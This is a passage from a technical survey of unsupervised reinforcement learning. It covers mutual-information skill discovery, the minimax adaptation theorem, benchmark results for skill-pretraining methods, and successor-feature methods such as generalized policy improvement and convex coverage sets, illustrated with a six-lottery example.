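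Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm uses almost the same rewards, but the resulting policies only collect data, so none of them has to be optimal for the real reward.

Yang and colleagues find the vertices one at a time. At each step, their method looks for the policy whose occupancy is furthest from every mixture of the policies found so far. It measures distance by how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance). If the outcomes in the six-lottery example are all 1 apart and the agent starts with "favours A", the next policy is "splits B and C", which is 0.8 away. The other two "favours" actions are 0.7 away. Every step finds a new vertex until none are left. Yang and colleagues say this solves the vertex discovery problem, and that an earlier method based on successor features was the first to solve it. But the number of steps equals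 the number of vertices, which can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each step requires finding the furthest policy exactly.

### Where real skill learning differs

The theorem describes a learner that finds the true maximum, but real training can stop short of it. Suppose an agent with three codes starts with the three "splits" actions. Outcomes A and B each give the code for "splits A and B" a reward of log(1.5) = 0.405, while C brings a large penalty because that code never leads there. "Splits A and B" is therefore already the best action for that code. The same holds for the other two codes, so neither the skills nor the discriminator changes, and the mutual information stays at 0.405. This agent does well under the reward (1, 1, 0) but gets only 0.5 under (1, 0, 0). A learner that could assign probabilities to all policies directly, as in the abstract model, would move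 past this point by shifting some probability to the "favours" actions.

In practice, skills also share the parameters of one network, which may not be able to represent every policy. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this could leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate regions. They don't know whether practical methods learn fewer distinct skills as a result.

The limit of |S| skills matters little when an agent sees through a camera and has more possible states than it could ever visit. A different problem arises when states are continuous. If a robot arm can stop reliably at any of a million points within a square millimetre, a discriminator could tell a million skills apart, but they would all earn nearly the same reward if it varies smoothly with position. Ji and colleagues prove that in such environments the mutual information can grow without limit while the benefit of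 choosing among the skills shrinks towards zero.

Finally, the agent may switch skills during an episode. If one skill turns left at two junctions and another turns right at both, switching from one to the other at the second junction produces a route that neither skill takes. Switching can't help with the six lotteries, where there is only one decision.

The agent can also continue training from one of its skills, which makes a missing vertex matter less. In the DIAYN experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each of three simulated robots and trained it further on the task's reward. All three robots learned faster than they did from random initial weights, though the comparison didn't count pretraining. The 2021 paper proves that the average occupancy of the skills is the best starting point in a particular worst-case sense.

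## Mutual-information skills as the best worst-case starting point

An agent whose skills don't include the optimal policy can still train further once it has the reward, and how much training it needs depends on where it starts. Eysenbach and colleagues model this as a contest between the agent and an adversary who picks the reward. They prove that the agent's best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

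### The cost of adapting

The agent first picks a starting occupancy q. The adversary sees q and picks a reward r, which can be any list of real numbers, one per state. The agent then moves to a new occupancy d and pays its remaining regret plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of d from q. If it moves in the cheapest way, it pays

cost(q, r) = min over d of [ max over d⁺ of Σ d⁺(s) r(s) − Σ d(s) r(s) + KL(d ‖ q) ]

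where q, d and d⁺ must all be achievable occupancies. The first two terms in the brackets are the regret of d. The main theorem of the 2021 paper is

min over q of max over r of cost(q, r) = max over p(z) of I(s; z)

and the best q is the average Σ p(z) d_z under the p(z) that maximises mutual information. The agent can produce this occupancy by drawing a skill at random at the start of each episode.

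In the six-lottery example, the best start is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the adversary picks the reward (1, 0, 0). Staying put leaves a regret of 0.467, and moving all the way to "favours A" removes the regret but incurs a penalty of 0.460. Moving about halfway, to (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), gives a lower total of 0.347, with a regret of 0.224 and a penalty of 0.123. If the adversary raises the reward for A to log 8, or about 2.08, the agent's best response is to move all the way, for a total of 0.460. If the agent responds optimally, its total is never higher than this for any reward. This worst-case total matches the maximum mutual information of 0.460 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

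If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the adversary's most damaging choices are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The uniform distribution is still the best start, by symmetry, and the value of the contest falls to 0.347.

### From the adversary's reward to a distance

The proof works backwards from the agent's last move. Suppose for now that the agent can move to any distribution over states. Write

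d_r(s) = q(s) e^r(s) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s) e^r(s)

This operation is called exponential tilting. It multiplies the starting share of each state by a factor that grows with the state's reward, then rescales the shares to sum to one. Eysenbach and colleagues find this response with the calculus of variations, but rearranging the terms also works:

KL(d ‖ q) − Σ d(s) r(s) = KL(d ‖ d_r) − log Z

A divergence is never negative, so the agent minimizes its objective by moving to d_r. The minimum is the best achievable return minus log Z.

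Next comes the adversary. The reward and the optimal occupancy d⁺ both maximise the agent's cost, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter, and the adversary can pick d⁺ first and then look for the worst reward that goes with it. The same rearrangement gives

Σ d⁺(s) r(s) − log Z = KL(d⁺ ‖ q) − KL(d⁺ ‖ d_r)

The right-hand side is largest when d_r equals d⁺, which happens if

r(s) = log [d⁺(s) / q(s)] + b

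for any constant b. The worst reward is therefore just large enough to make the agent go all the way to d⁺. For "favours A" and a uniform start, the formula gives 0.875 for A and −1.204 for B and C. Adding 1.204 to each turns this into the reward of log 8 used above. If d⁺ never visits some state, the formula gives minus infinity there, and the adversary can only approach the maximum with larger and larger penalties.

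The agent's remaining problem is to pick the q whose divergence to the furthest achievable occupancy is smallest. Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to placing a facility so that the most distant customer is as close as possible.

### A restriction that the published proof drops

The cost is defined only for moves to an *achievable* occupancy, but the tilted distribution d_r may not be achievable, and the published proof doesn't address this. In the six-lottery example with a uniform start, a reward of 5 for A and 0 elsewhere gives a tilted distribution with 98.7% of the time in A, but no policy can exceed 80%. The proof's formula gives a cost of 0.085, while the lowest cost of any achievable move is 0.460, for the move to "favours A".

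The theorem is still true, and a short argument that isn't in the paper repairs the proof. For any start q, let D be the largest divergence KL(d⁺ ‖ q) over all achievable occupancies d⁺.

- Removing a restriction on the agent can only make adapting cheaper. Without the restriction, the adversary can force a cost of D, or come as close to it as it likes. With the restriction, it can therefore force at least as much.
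- Whatever the reward, the agent can move straight to an optimal occupancy for it, which is achievable by definition. Its regret is then zero and its penalty is at most D.

So the worst-case loss is D with or without the restriction. Since this holds for every start, the best start is the same too. The agent must also begin at an achievable occupancy, and the best start is one because an average of skills is always achievable.

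### Where the equality comes from

The last step of the proof is the redundancy-capacity theorem, a result about data compression. Robert Gallager proved it in an unpublished manuscript, which *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) dates to September 1976, and Boris Ryabko published a proof in 1979.

Suppose an engineer must design a code without knowing which of several sources will produce the data. Efficient codes give short codewords to common symbols, so the engineer must assume some distribution q over symbols. If the data follow a distribution d, the code wastes an average of KL(d ‖ q) nats per symbol, ignoring the rounding of codeword lengths, and this waste is called the redundancy. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) states Gallager's result using a virtual channel whose input is the identity of the source and whose output is the data. The smallest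 worst-case redundancy equals the capacity of this channel, the most information its output can carry about its input. For skills, the policies correspond to the sources and the states to the symbols.

The proof uses two earlier facts about skills. First, for any q, the skills' average divergence from q is I(s; z) plus the divergence of their mean m from q. The furthest policy is at least as far from q as the average skill, so its divergence is at least I(s; z) for every q. Second, when the skills maximise mutual information, no policy diverges from m by more than I(s; z). So q = m attains the lower bound, and no other q has a smaller worst-case divergence.

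*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) extends the theorem to a family of divergences and credits Csiszár with interpreting the capacity as the radius of the set of distributions. Merhav and Feder proved a stronger version for codes: the best worst-case code is also close to the best possible for most sources. For an agent, this would mean that no other start is much closer to more than a small fraction of the skills, though the result is weak when the capacity is as small as 0.460 nats.

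The theorem can also be used to check a set of skills that training has not perfected. For any skills, the capacity lies between their mutual information and the divergence of the policy furthest from their mean. Suppose an agent in the six-lottery example has learned only "favours A" and "favours B", and uses them equally often. Their mutual information is 0.310, and the divergence of "favours C" from their mean is 1.363. This gap is wide enough that the mean could be a poor start. It is in fact a poor one, because the best start has a worst-case divergence of only 0.460.

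Skills with less than the maximum mutual information can also have the right average. The three "splits" actions, where training can get stuck, have the same average as the three "favours" actions, so they give the agent the same ideal starting point.

### What a high capacity means

In a given environment, pretraining can't change the capacity. It can only find the starting point whose worst-case cost equals it. Across environments, a larger capacity means that the agent can bring about more distinct outcomes, and therefore that the worst-case cost of adapting is *higher*. If the agent can reach any one of 1,000 outcomes with certainty, the capacity is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. With only one possible outcome it is zero, because there is nothing to prepare for. (The POWER measure, which averages a state's best attainable value over rewards, counts a wide choice of outcomes as an advantage.)

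The figure of 6.9 depends on the adversary being able to use rewards of any size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always stay at its starting point and have a regret of at most 1. With many outcomes, capacity can therefore greatly overstate how much the agent can lose under rewards in this range. The relative weight of regret and divergence is also arbitrary. If each nat of divergence counts as λ units of return instead of one, the value with unlimited rewards becomes λ times the capacity, and the best starting point doesn't change.

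The minimax start usually differs from the maximum-entropy start, which spreads the agent's time as evenly as possible over the states. In the earlier three-action example from Yang and colleagues, the skills' mean is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and the furthest policy has a divergence of 0.253 from it. The agent could make the distribution perfectly even by mixing all three actions, but the furthest policy would then have a divergence of 0.297. The minimax start favours states that some policy visits especially often, which maximizing entropy doesn't take into account.

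### An idealised way of learning

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest two readings of the divergence penalty. It could represent the effort of learning the new behaviour. It could also guard against overfitting by limiting how much the agent changes its behaviour when it has seen only a few noisy samples of the reward.

Under the first reading, adaptation amounts to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which measures the size of a step by how much a distribution changes. Here the distribution is the occupancy, so computing the step requires knowing how each change to the policy would affect which states the agent visits. The usual natural policy gradient accounts only for changes in action probabilities and is much easier to estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues call their version a very strong hypothetical algorithm, since it explores directly in the space of occupancies. Real agents change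 the parameters of a network and have to collect data to find out what each change does. Methods that learn to adapt in parameter space usually optimise the average result over a set of training tasks, whereas this theorem concerns the worst reward.

The penalty can also be a poor guide to how long learning takes. If a starting point visits some state with probability one in a million, the penalty for moving there completely is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. An agent that learns by trial and error might need a million episodes to see the state once. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of this number, so it greatly understates how hard it is to learn about rare states.

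### The average or the nearest skill

The best starting point in the theorem is the average of the skills. Yang and colleagues object that most practical methods start from one of the skills instead, so the theorem explains little about why they work. They propose a different measure, the worst-case adaptation cost, which is the largest distance from a task's optimal occupancy to the closest skill. They show that making each skill easier to tell apart from the others could reduce this cost.

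The six-lottery example shows that starting from a skill can be better or worse than starting from the average. Suppose the agent has the three "favours" actions as skills and sees the reward before deciding which to start from. If one of those skills is optimal for the reward, the agent can start from it and doesn't need to adapt. But if "splits A and B" is optimal, the average is the better starting point, because "splits A and B" has a divergence of 0.405 from the average and 0.570 from the nearest skill.

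| Starting point | Worst-case cost, any reward | Worst-case cost, rewards from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three "favours" actions | 0.460 | 0.347 |
| Best of the three, chosen after seeing the reward | 0.570 | At most 0.1 |
| "Favours A", whatever the reward | 1.609 | At most 0.8 |

The average has the better worst case when rewards are unlimited, but the best skill is far better when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the agent can keep using it and accept a regret of at most 0.1. The comparison somewhat favours the second row, because neither cost includes the work of evaluating every skill to find the best one. If the agent has to commit to one skill in advance, the adversary can pick a reward for which that skill is a very bad starting point.

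Yang and colleagues also consider replacing the divergence with the Wasserstein distance. One of their objectives adds up the distances between all pairs of skills. The skills that maximize this sum can include more vertices than those that maximize mutual information, but they caution that skills further apart do not always make adaptation easier.

### Fine-tuning on the standard benchmark

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which most later work uses to test whether pretrained skills help an agent in practice. The benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a quadruped, and an arm called Jaco that reaches for targets. An agent trains for two million steps without the task's reward and then for 100,000 steps with it. The benchmark compares its score with that of an agent trained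 on the task's reward for two million steps.

Laskin and colleagues tested eight pretraining methods, all built on the same learning algorithm and each run with ten random seeds. The best reached 40% to 70% of the reference score. Methods that learn skills did worse as a group than those that seek out novel or varied states. When the agent received joint positions and speeds instead of images, starting from random weights was competitive with most pretraining methods. Longer pretraining did not reliably help either, since performance stayed flat or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons.

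Those results are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal scores from images with an agent that learns a model of the environment. The paper also points out, as a weakness of the benchmark, that the environment is almost identical in both phases, which makes it easier for an agent with a model to do well.

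*AMPED* (2025) reran several older methods alongside its own, again with ten seeds. DIAYN, the skill-learning method described earlier, has the objective closest to the theorem's. DDPG is the underlying learning algorithm without a pretraining objective, and APT explores widely but learns no skills. CIC and AMPED combine skill learning with exploration. For each robot, the table gives each method's total score on the four tasks after fine-tuning.

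| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2,499 | 1,308 | 436 |
| DIAYN | 1,662 | 2,001 | 76 |
| CIC | 2,904 | 2,345 | 573 |
| APT | 3,112 | 2,767 | 483 |
| AMPED | 3,036 | 2,824 | 555 |

Starting from DIAYN's skills raised the quadruped's score by 53% but lowered the walker's by 33% and the arm's by 83%. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) also reports that DIAYN scored higher than DDPG on the quadruped and much lower on the other two robots. So pretraining for distinguishable skills can lead to worse performance than no pretraining.

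These tests don't refute the theorem, because it doesn't cover average results on twelve chosen tasks or agents that adapt their network parameters. However, the tests use the skills in a way that is close to the theorem's recommendation. In the comparison above, the agents picked a skill uniformly at random during fine-tuning and switched to another every 50 steps, so they started from something like an average of the skills.

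### Why the skills are poor starting points

Skills with maximal mutual information would together visit every state the agent can reach, but skills learned in practice don't. In a maze test in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, DIAYN's ten skills followed clearly different paths but never reached the upper right corner. CIC covered the maze best, though its skills' paths overlapped. Once the discriminator can identify every skill, the agent gains little reward from exploring further, even though reaching new states would let it find a better set of skills.

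*AMPED* measured this conflict. During pretraining, the agent computes one update to make its skills more distinct and another to make it explore more. The two updates pointed in opposing directions in over 99.9% of samples for the walker and quadruped, and in 78% for the arm. AMPED removes from one update the part that works against the other. Without this step, scores fell by 4% for the walker, 9% for the quadruped and 27% for the arm.

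Exploration mattered more than distinct skills for the two walking robots. Removing AMPED's bonus for novel states lowered their scores by 21% and 16%, while removing the term that separates skills lowered them by 6% and 2%. But for the arm, removing the separation term lowered the score by 17%, and removing the bonus did not lower it. APT, which has no skills, came within 1% of AMPED's total score. AMPED led by about 10% on a normalised average that leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

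AMPED also trained a selector to choose the skill at each step of fine-tuning. Compared with choosing skills at random, the selector raised the quadruped's score from 2,824 to 3,010 and the arm's from 555 to 581, but made almost no difference for the walker. Using more skills did not always improve the score. The quadruped scored 2,066 with 8 skills, 3,010 with 16 and 1,623 with 32, although the results for 8 and 32 skills come from only three seeds.

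### Rewarding distance instead of distinctness

Many newer methods replace mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes the common form, which rewards a skill with code z for each step from s to s′ by

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ is a learned function that maps each state to a vector, constrained so that the distance between two vectors never exceeds the distance between their states. Each code is a direction in that vector space, and the agent gets more reward the further it moves in that direction. This reward keeps growing with distance, whereas a discriminator-based reward stops growing once the discriminator assigns the code probability 1.

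*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) describes skills based on such distances as transferring better to downstream tasks. METRA, a leading method of this kind, has nevertheless scored below other methods on benchmarks. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, its normalised average over the middle half of the results is 61%, compared with 75% for CIC, 68% for APT and 77% for SD3, the paper's own method. In *AMPED*, METRA scored below plain DDPG on all three robots. That paper had to reimplement METRA for the benchmark, and notes that METRA was designed for agents that learn from images, where it had previously outperformed CIC. But METRA also trailed CIC with images in the SD3 experiments, scoring 54% on the quadruped against CIC's 76%.

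On a simulated humanoid, which has many more joints, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that METRA scored close to zero on every task. It failed unless the researchers gave it unlabelled data or restricted which variables its skills should change.

Differences of a few percent between methods on this benchmark mean little, because scores for the same method vary so much between papers. APT's twelve task scores add up to 5,166 in the SD3 paper and 6,362 in *AMPED*. That gap is larger than the one between APT and CIC in either paper.

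## Policy sets that cover every reward in a linear family

Mutual-information skills can miss the best policy for a reward because their training doesn't use rewards. A designer who hasn't chosen the reward yet may still know what it will depend on. For a delivery robot, it might be a weighted sum of speed, energy use and wear. An agent can prepare for all such weightings, and some methods provably give an optimal policy for whichever weights are chosen later.

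### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards of the form

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

where φ is a list of d features of each step and w is a list of d weights. The features are the same for every task, and only the weights change. One of their examples is a producer whose range of goods is stable while the prices vary. The quantities sold are the features and the prices are the weights.

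If the reward is a weighted sum of features, so is the value of a policy. The successor features of a policy π are

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The expected return from that point is then Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. This is the occupancy identity again, with features in place of states. If there is one feature per state, the successor features are the policy's occupancy without the factor 1 − γ.

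The agent can learn the successor features ψ before it knows the reward weights w. For a given state and action, ψ equals the current features φ plus γ times the expected successor features at the next step. An ordinary value function satisfies the same equation with a reward in place of φ, so any method that learns values can learn ψ.

In the six-lottery example, let the two features record whether the outcome is A and whether it is B. With the earlier scaling, the successor features of "favours A" are (0.8, 0.1), so its return under the weights (1, 1) is 0.9.

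### Choosing among stored policies in every state

Suppose the agent has stored several policies with their successor features, and the weights arrive. It can compute each policy's return from the start and follow the best one throughout. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, call this the set-max policy. In generalized policy improvement (GPI), introduced by Barreto and colleagues, the agent instead compares the stored policies again in every state, and takes the action a with the largest value of

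maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

where i runs over the stored policies. If the successor features are exact, this does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. The chosen action, followed by some stored policy, is worth at least as much as following any stored policy from the current state. At the next state the agent chooses again in the same way, which can't lower the value, and the argument repeats for every later step.

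GPI can also do better than all the stored policies. Suppose an agent turns left or right at each of two junctions and ends in one of four rooms. It has stored "always left" and "always right", and the reward is 1 only in the room reached by turning left and then right. Neither stored policy reaches that room. At the first junction, turning left and then following "always right" is worth 1, so the agent turns left. At the second it turns right and gets the reward.

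But GPI isn't always optimal. If the agent has stored only "always left" and the reward is 1 for right-right and 0.1 for left-left, turning right at the first junction appears worthless because the stored policy would turn left at the second. The agent goes left twice and gets 0.1.

The six lotteries involve only one decision, so it doesn't matter which policy the agent follows afterwards. The successor features of any policy therefore give the correct values of all six actions, and GPI with one stored policy is optimal for every reward. The lottery examples below use the set-max policy instead of GPI to show which policies a set needs in general.

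### What the nearest trained task guarantees

Suppose each stored policy is optimal for some weights wⱼ. Barreto and colleagues prove that the GPI policy for new weights w satisfies

Q\*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + η)

for every state and action. Here Q\* is the optimal value for w, Q is the value of the GPI policy, φ_max is the largest length of any feature vector, and η is the largest error in the agent's estimates of the stored policies' values under w.

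The distance term arises because replacing wⱼ with w changes the reward at any step by at most φ_max ‖w − wⱼ‖, and so changes the value of any policy by at most φ_max ‖w − wⱼ‖/(1 − γ). The stored policy's value may fall by this much and the value of the best policy for w may rise by this much, which gives the factor of 2. GPI does at least as well as the stored policy, apart from a loss of at most 2η/(1 − γ) due to errors in the estimates.

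The bound is vacuous when the distance from w to the nearest wⱼ is at least ‖w‖. Rewards are at most φ_max ‖w‖ in absolute value, so the values of any two policies differ by at most 2φ_max ‖w‖/(1 − γ), and the bound is then at least that large. For weights of length 1, this happens when the angle between w and wⱼ is at least 60 degrees. Multiplying wⱼ by a positive number does not change its optimal policy, so the bound can instead use the distance from w to the nearest positive multiple of wⱼ, without further training. If the estimates are exact, this makes the bound informative at any angle below 90 degrees.

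Estimation errors alone can make the bound vacuous. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 200, so errors of 1% of the largest possible value are enough.

Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights with balls centred on trained tasks, so that every new task is close to one of them. This takes many policies. Suppose φ_max is 1, the weights have length 1, and the regret should be at most 0.1 after multiplying by 1 − γ. The bound then requires every w to lie within 0.05 of a trained task. With two features, that takes 63 tasks spaced around a circle, and with ten features, more than 10¹². The six lotteries, however, never need more than six policies. The bound depends only on distances between tasks, not on how many neighbouring tasks share an optimal policy.

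In practice, GPI can do well with few trained tasks. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects in four connected rooms, with the rewards for three kinds of object changing every 20,000 steps over 250 tasks. Its average return was more than twice that of an older method for reusing policies, which had about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on four targets got steadily better at reaching eight targets it had never trained on.

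### The smallest set that loses nothing

A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every permitted w. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, take the idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the weights express how much a user cares about each objective. A policy with successor features ψ, averaged over starting states, belongs to the set if there is some w for which

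ψ · w ≥ ψ′ · w

for the successor features ψ′ of every other policy. When policies tie, the smallest such set keeps only as many as it needs.

The features project the occupancy polytope onto a d-dimensional space. The smallest convex coverage set has one policy for each corner of this projection that is the unique best point for some permitted w. Many corners of the original polytope fall inside the projection, so the agent does not need their policies.

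If the features are again those for outcomes A and B, and neither weight can be negative, three policies are enough. They are "favours A", with outcome probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), "favours B", with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and "splits A and B", with (0.5, 0.5, 0). "Favours A" is best when A's weight is more than 4/3 times B's, "favours B" is best when B's is more than 4/3 times A's, and "splits A and B" is best in between. If the weights can also be negative, the reward may penalise A or B, and the agent needs all six policies.

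Alegre and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to one, and say this loses no generality because rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policies. However, changing the reward's sign does change them. The restriction is harmless if the features add up to the same number at every step, because adding the same amount to every weight then only adds a constant to the reward, and a large enough amount makes every weight non-negative. In the lotteries, one feature per outcome would meet this condition, but features for A and B alone don't, because they add up to 1 in A and B and to 0 in C. A designer who wants to allow penalties must add features that make the sum constant.

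### Finding the set one task at a time

The algorithm of Alegre and colleagues, called SFOLS, chooses which tasks to train on so that the policies end up forming a convex coverage set:

1. Queue the tasks that put all the weight on a single feature.
2. Take the task with the highest priority, train an optimal policy for it and compute its successor features.
3. If these are new, store the policy and find the new corner weights, where the value of the best stored policy changes slope as the weights vary.
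4. Queue each corner weight, giving priority to those where a new policy could improve most on the stored ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

If no new policy improves on the stored ones at any corner weight, none does at any other weight. In the region between corners, a single stored policy is the best of those stored, and its value is linear in w. The optimal value is the maximum of many linear functions, so it is convex. The optimal value minus the stored policy's value is therefore also convex, and its maximum over the region is at a corner.

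For outcomes A and B, training on reward weights (1, 0) gives the policy "favours A", and training on (0, 1) gives "favours B". The two policies tie at (1/2, 1/2), where each returns 0.45. Training on those weights gives a third policy, "splits A and B", which returns 0.5. This creates new corners at (4/7, 3/7), where the third policy ties with "favours A", and at (3/7, 4/7), where it ties with "favours B". Training at these two corners finds no better policy, so the algorithm stops after five training runs with three policies.

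The priorities come from the same convexity. The optimal values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both 0.8, so the optimal value halfway between can't exceed 0.8, and a new policy there could add at most 0.35. Alegre and colleagues prove that this bound is equivalent to one that Nemecek and Parr (2021) used for a policy cache. Nemecek and Parr's agent receives tasks in random order and uses the bound to decide whether to add a new policy to the cache. If the agent has stored "favours A" and "favours B" and the next task is (0.9, 0.1), "favours A" returns 0.73 and no policy can return more than 0.8, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the agent can skip training. The size of the cache depends on the tolerance and on the tasks that arrive. Nemecek and Parr don't provide a way to choose which tasks to train on.

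When SFOLS finishes, both GPI and the set-max policy are optimal for every permitted w. If each training run only gets within ε of the optimum, the set-max policy is within ε of optimal for every permitted w. The number of runs is at most on the order of the number of policies in the set plus the number of corner weights, a total that generally grows exponentially with d. With one feature per state, SFOLS would solve the vertex discovery problem, but Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical.

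One test of SFOLS used Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The convex coverage set has ten policies, one per treasure. With GPI, three stored policies were enough to be optimal for every weighting, but it took 13 iterations for the stored policies alone to form the whole set. On a simulated arm with four targets, SFOLS with GPI reached its best performance after five iterations. Training on randomly chosen tasks, as Nemecek and Parr do, still gave slightly worse performance after 15.

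### Why preparing for the worst reward stops early

Zahavy and colleagues look for a set of policies with the highest possible return under the worst reward, when the best policy in the set is used for each reward. The reward weights w can be positive or negative, with length at most 1. Their algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal for random weights, then finds the w for which the best policy in the set has the lowest return, which is a convex problem and easy to solve. The agent trains a policy for that w, adds it to the set and repeats. Each new policy strictly raises the worst-case return, and the algorithm stops when no single policy can raise it further.

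In the six-lottery example with one feature per outcome, suppose the agent starts with "favours A". The worst reward penalises A most, and the best response to it is "splits B and C". A 5:7 mixture of these two actions makes all three outcomes equally likely, so if one action returns less than the average reward across outcomes, the other must return more. The worst reward for the pair is therefore the same penalty, −1/√3, on every outcome. Every policy returns −0.577 under that reward, so the algorithm stops with two policies. Under the reward (0, 1, 0), the better of the two returns 0.5, although a return of 0.8 is available.

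The algorithm achieves its objective. Whenever the successor features are non-negative and sum to one, equal penalties on all d features give every policy a return of −1/√d, so no set of policies can have a higher worst-case return. But the return for a reward can be low either because the stored policies are unsuitable or because no policy can do well under that reward, and the algorithm does not distinguish between these cases. To guarantee low regret, it would have to compare each return with the best achievable one for that reward, as SFOLS does.

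The worst-case method also stopped early in tests by Alegre and colleagues. In Deep Sea Treasure, it learned no new policies once it had solved the task with the lowest optimal value. In a grid with four rooms and three kinds of object, it had the best set of policies for the first five iterations and then stopped improving.

Even so, worst-case sets can work well for other rewards. Zahavy and colleagues tested theirs on 500 random rewards in a 10-by-10 grid and compared it with sets trained on random tasks or on one feature at a time. The worst-case method needed two policies to reach an average return of 0.07, while the others needed four. To reach 0.1, it needed four policies, while the others needed seven and nine. It also produced varied ways of moving for simulated robots such as a cheetah and a walker, without training on the usual task rewards.

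### Covering the same rewards with fewer policies

A convex coverage set can be too large to learn, so researchers have looked for smaller sets that GPI or a similar method can combine. Alver and Precup (2022) train just d policies, each optimal for a reward that is positive for one feature and negative for all the others. According to Alegre and colleagues, these policies are guaranteed to be a sufficient basis only if transitions are deterministic, returns are undiscounted and the features are independent in a particular sense. In their four-room test, which used discounting, this set performed poorly on new tasks. The lotteries are random, so the guarantee does not cover them. For them, the set consists of the three "favours" actions, the same three that maximise mutual information.

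*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guarantee for every non-negative weighting but changes how the agent combines its policies. With GPI alone, the agent uses the task's weights w in every state. With the option keyboard, which Barreto and co-authors introduced in 2019, a learned meta-policy chooses a different list of weights for GPI in each state.

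In the four-room maze with two junctions, the convex coverage set has four policies when there is one feature per room, but a meta-policy that changes the weights along the way can reach any room with one stored policy. Suppose the agent has stored only "always left" and wants to reach the right-right room. At the first junction, the meta-policy can put all the weight on the right-left room, so the agent turns right. At the second, it moves the weight to the right-right room, and the agent turns right again.

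The algorithm starts with one policy and trains the meta-policy. It then checks whether the option keyboard can produce an optimal policy at each corner weight. If the keyboard fails on any of these tasks, the algorithm trains a new base policy for one of them, removes redundant base policies and updates the meta-policy. It stops when no failing task remains. The aim is a basis that is no larger than the convex coverage set but still yields an optimal policy for every w. The paper also proves that the option keyboard can solve some tasks whose rewards aren't linear in the features. In its experiments, the method outperformed earlier GPI-based methods, by a wider margin when there were more features.

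In exchange for the smaller basis, the agent must also train a meta-policy that works for every weighting. Alegre and colleagues argue that training one is often easier than learning policies from scratch, because the same weights can be used for many steps in a row.

### When the reward is outside the family

If a reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the features, the agent can use the closest weighted sum, usually found by least squares on labelled data. A policy's true value is then ψ · w plus the value of the leftover reward, r − φ · w, under that policy. The agent ignores this second part when it chooses actions.

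Suppose the lottery features are a constant and an indicator for outcome C, and the reward is (1, 0, 0). If the labelled data contain A and B equally often, least squares gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the best action for that estimate is "splits A and B". Its true return is 0.5, while "favours A" would return 0.8. The part of the reward that the fit misses, (0.5, −0.5, 0), adds 0.35 to the return of "favours A" and nothing to that of "splits A and B". Storing more policies wouldn't help, because the features don't distinguish A from B.

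Sometimes a reward falls outside the family only because the features lack a constant. With features for A and B alone, least squares fits the reward (0, 0, 1) with weights of zero, which make all six actions appear equally good. The weights (−1, −1) give (−1, −1, 0), which is the original reward lowered by 1 everywhere, so the best action is still "favours C". Adding a constant feature lets least squares find these weights.

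Di Ventura and colleagues extend the bound of Barreto and colleagues to rewards outside the linear family by adding 2/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute error of the linear fit. Least squares keeps the average squared error small on the data, but the error in a rare state can still be large. Their bound also omits the factor 2/(1 − γ) from the term for errors in the successor features, and a small example shows that this factor is needed. Suppose an agent in a single state earns 1 per step for one action and 0 for another, with γ = 0.9. If it has stored the policy that always earns 1, the two actions have values of 10 and 9. Estimation errors slightly above 0.5 can reverse their order, and the agent then never earns anything. Its loss in Q is 9, but without the factor the bound would be only slightly above 0.5.

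*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* describes ReLA, a method that learns the value of the leftover reward and uses it to correct the policy. ReLA requires the agent to interact with the environment after receiving the reward.

Adding features shrinks the leftover reward, but it also enlarges the family of tasks that the stored policies must cover. Di Ventura and colleagues computed both effects in a grid with 104 states, using features that recorded which block of the grid the agent was in. As the blocks became smaller, the error from the leftover reward disappeared, but with a fixed number of stored policies, the error from lacking a suitable one grew. They also tried universal successor features, in which a single model takes w as an input and predicts the successor features of the matching optimal policy. This removes the need for a suitable stored policy, but the predictions were less accurate,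 and the total error was similar.

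## Forward-backward representations and their guarantee for all rewards

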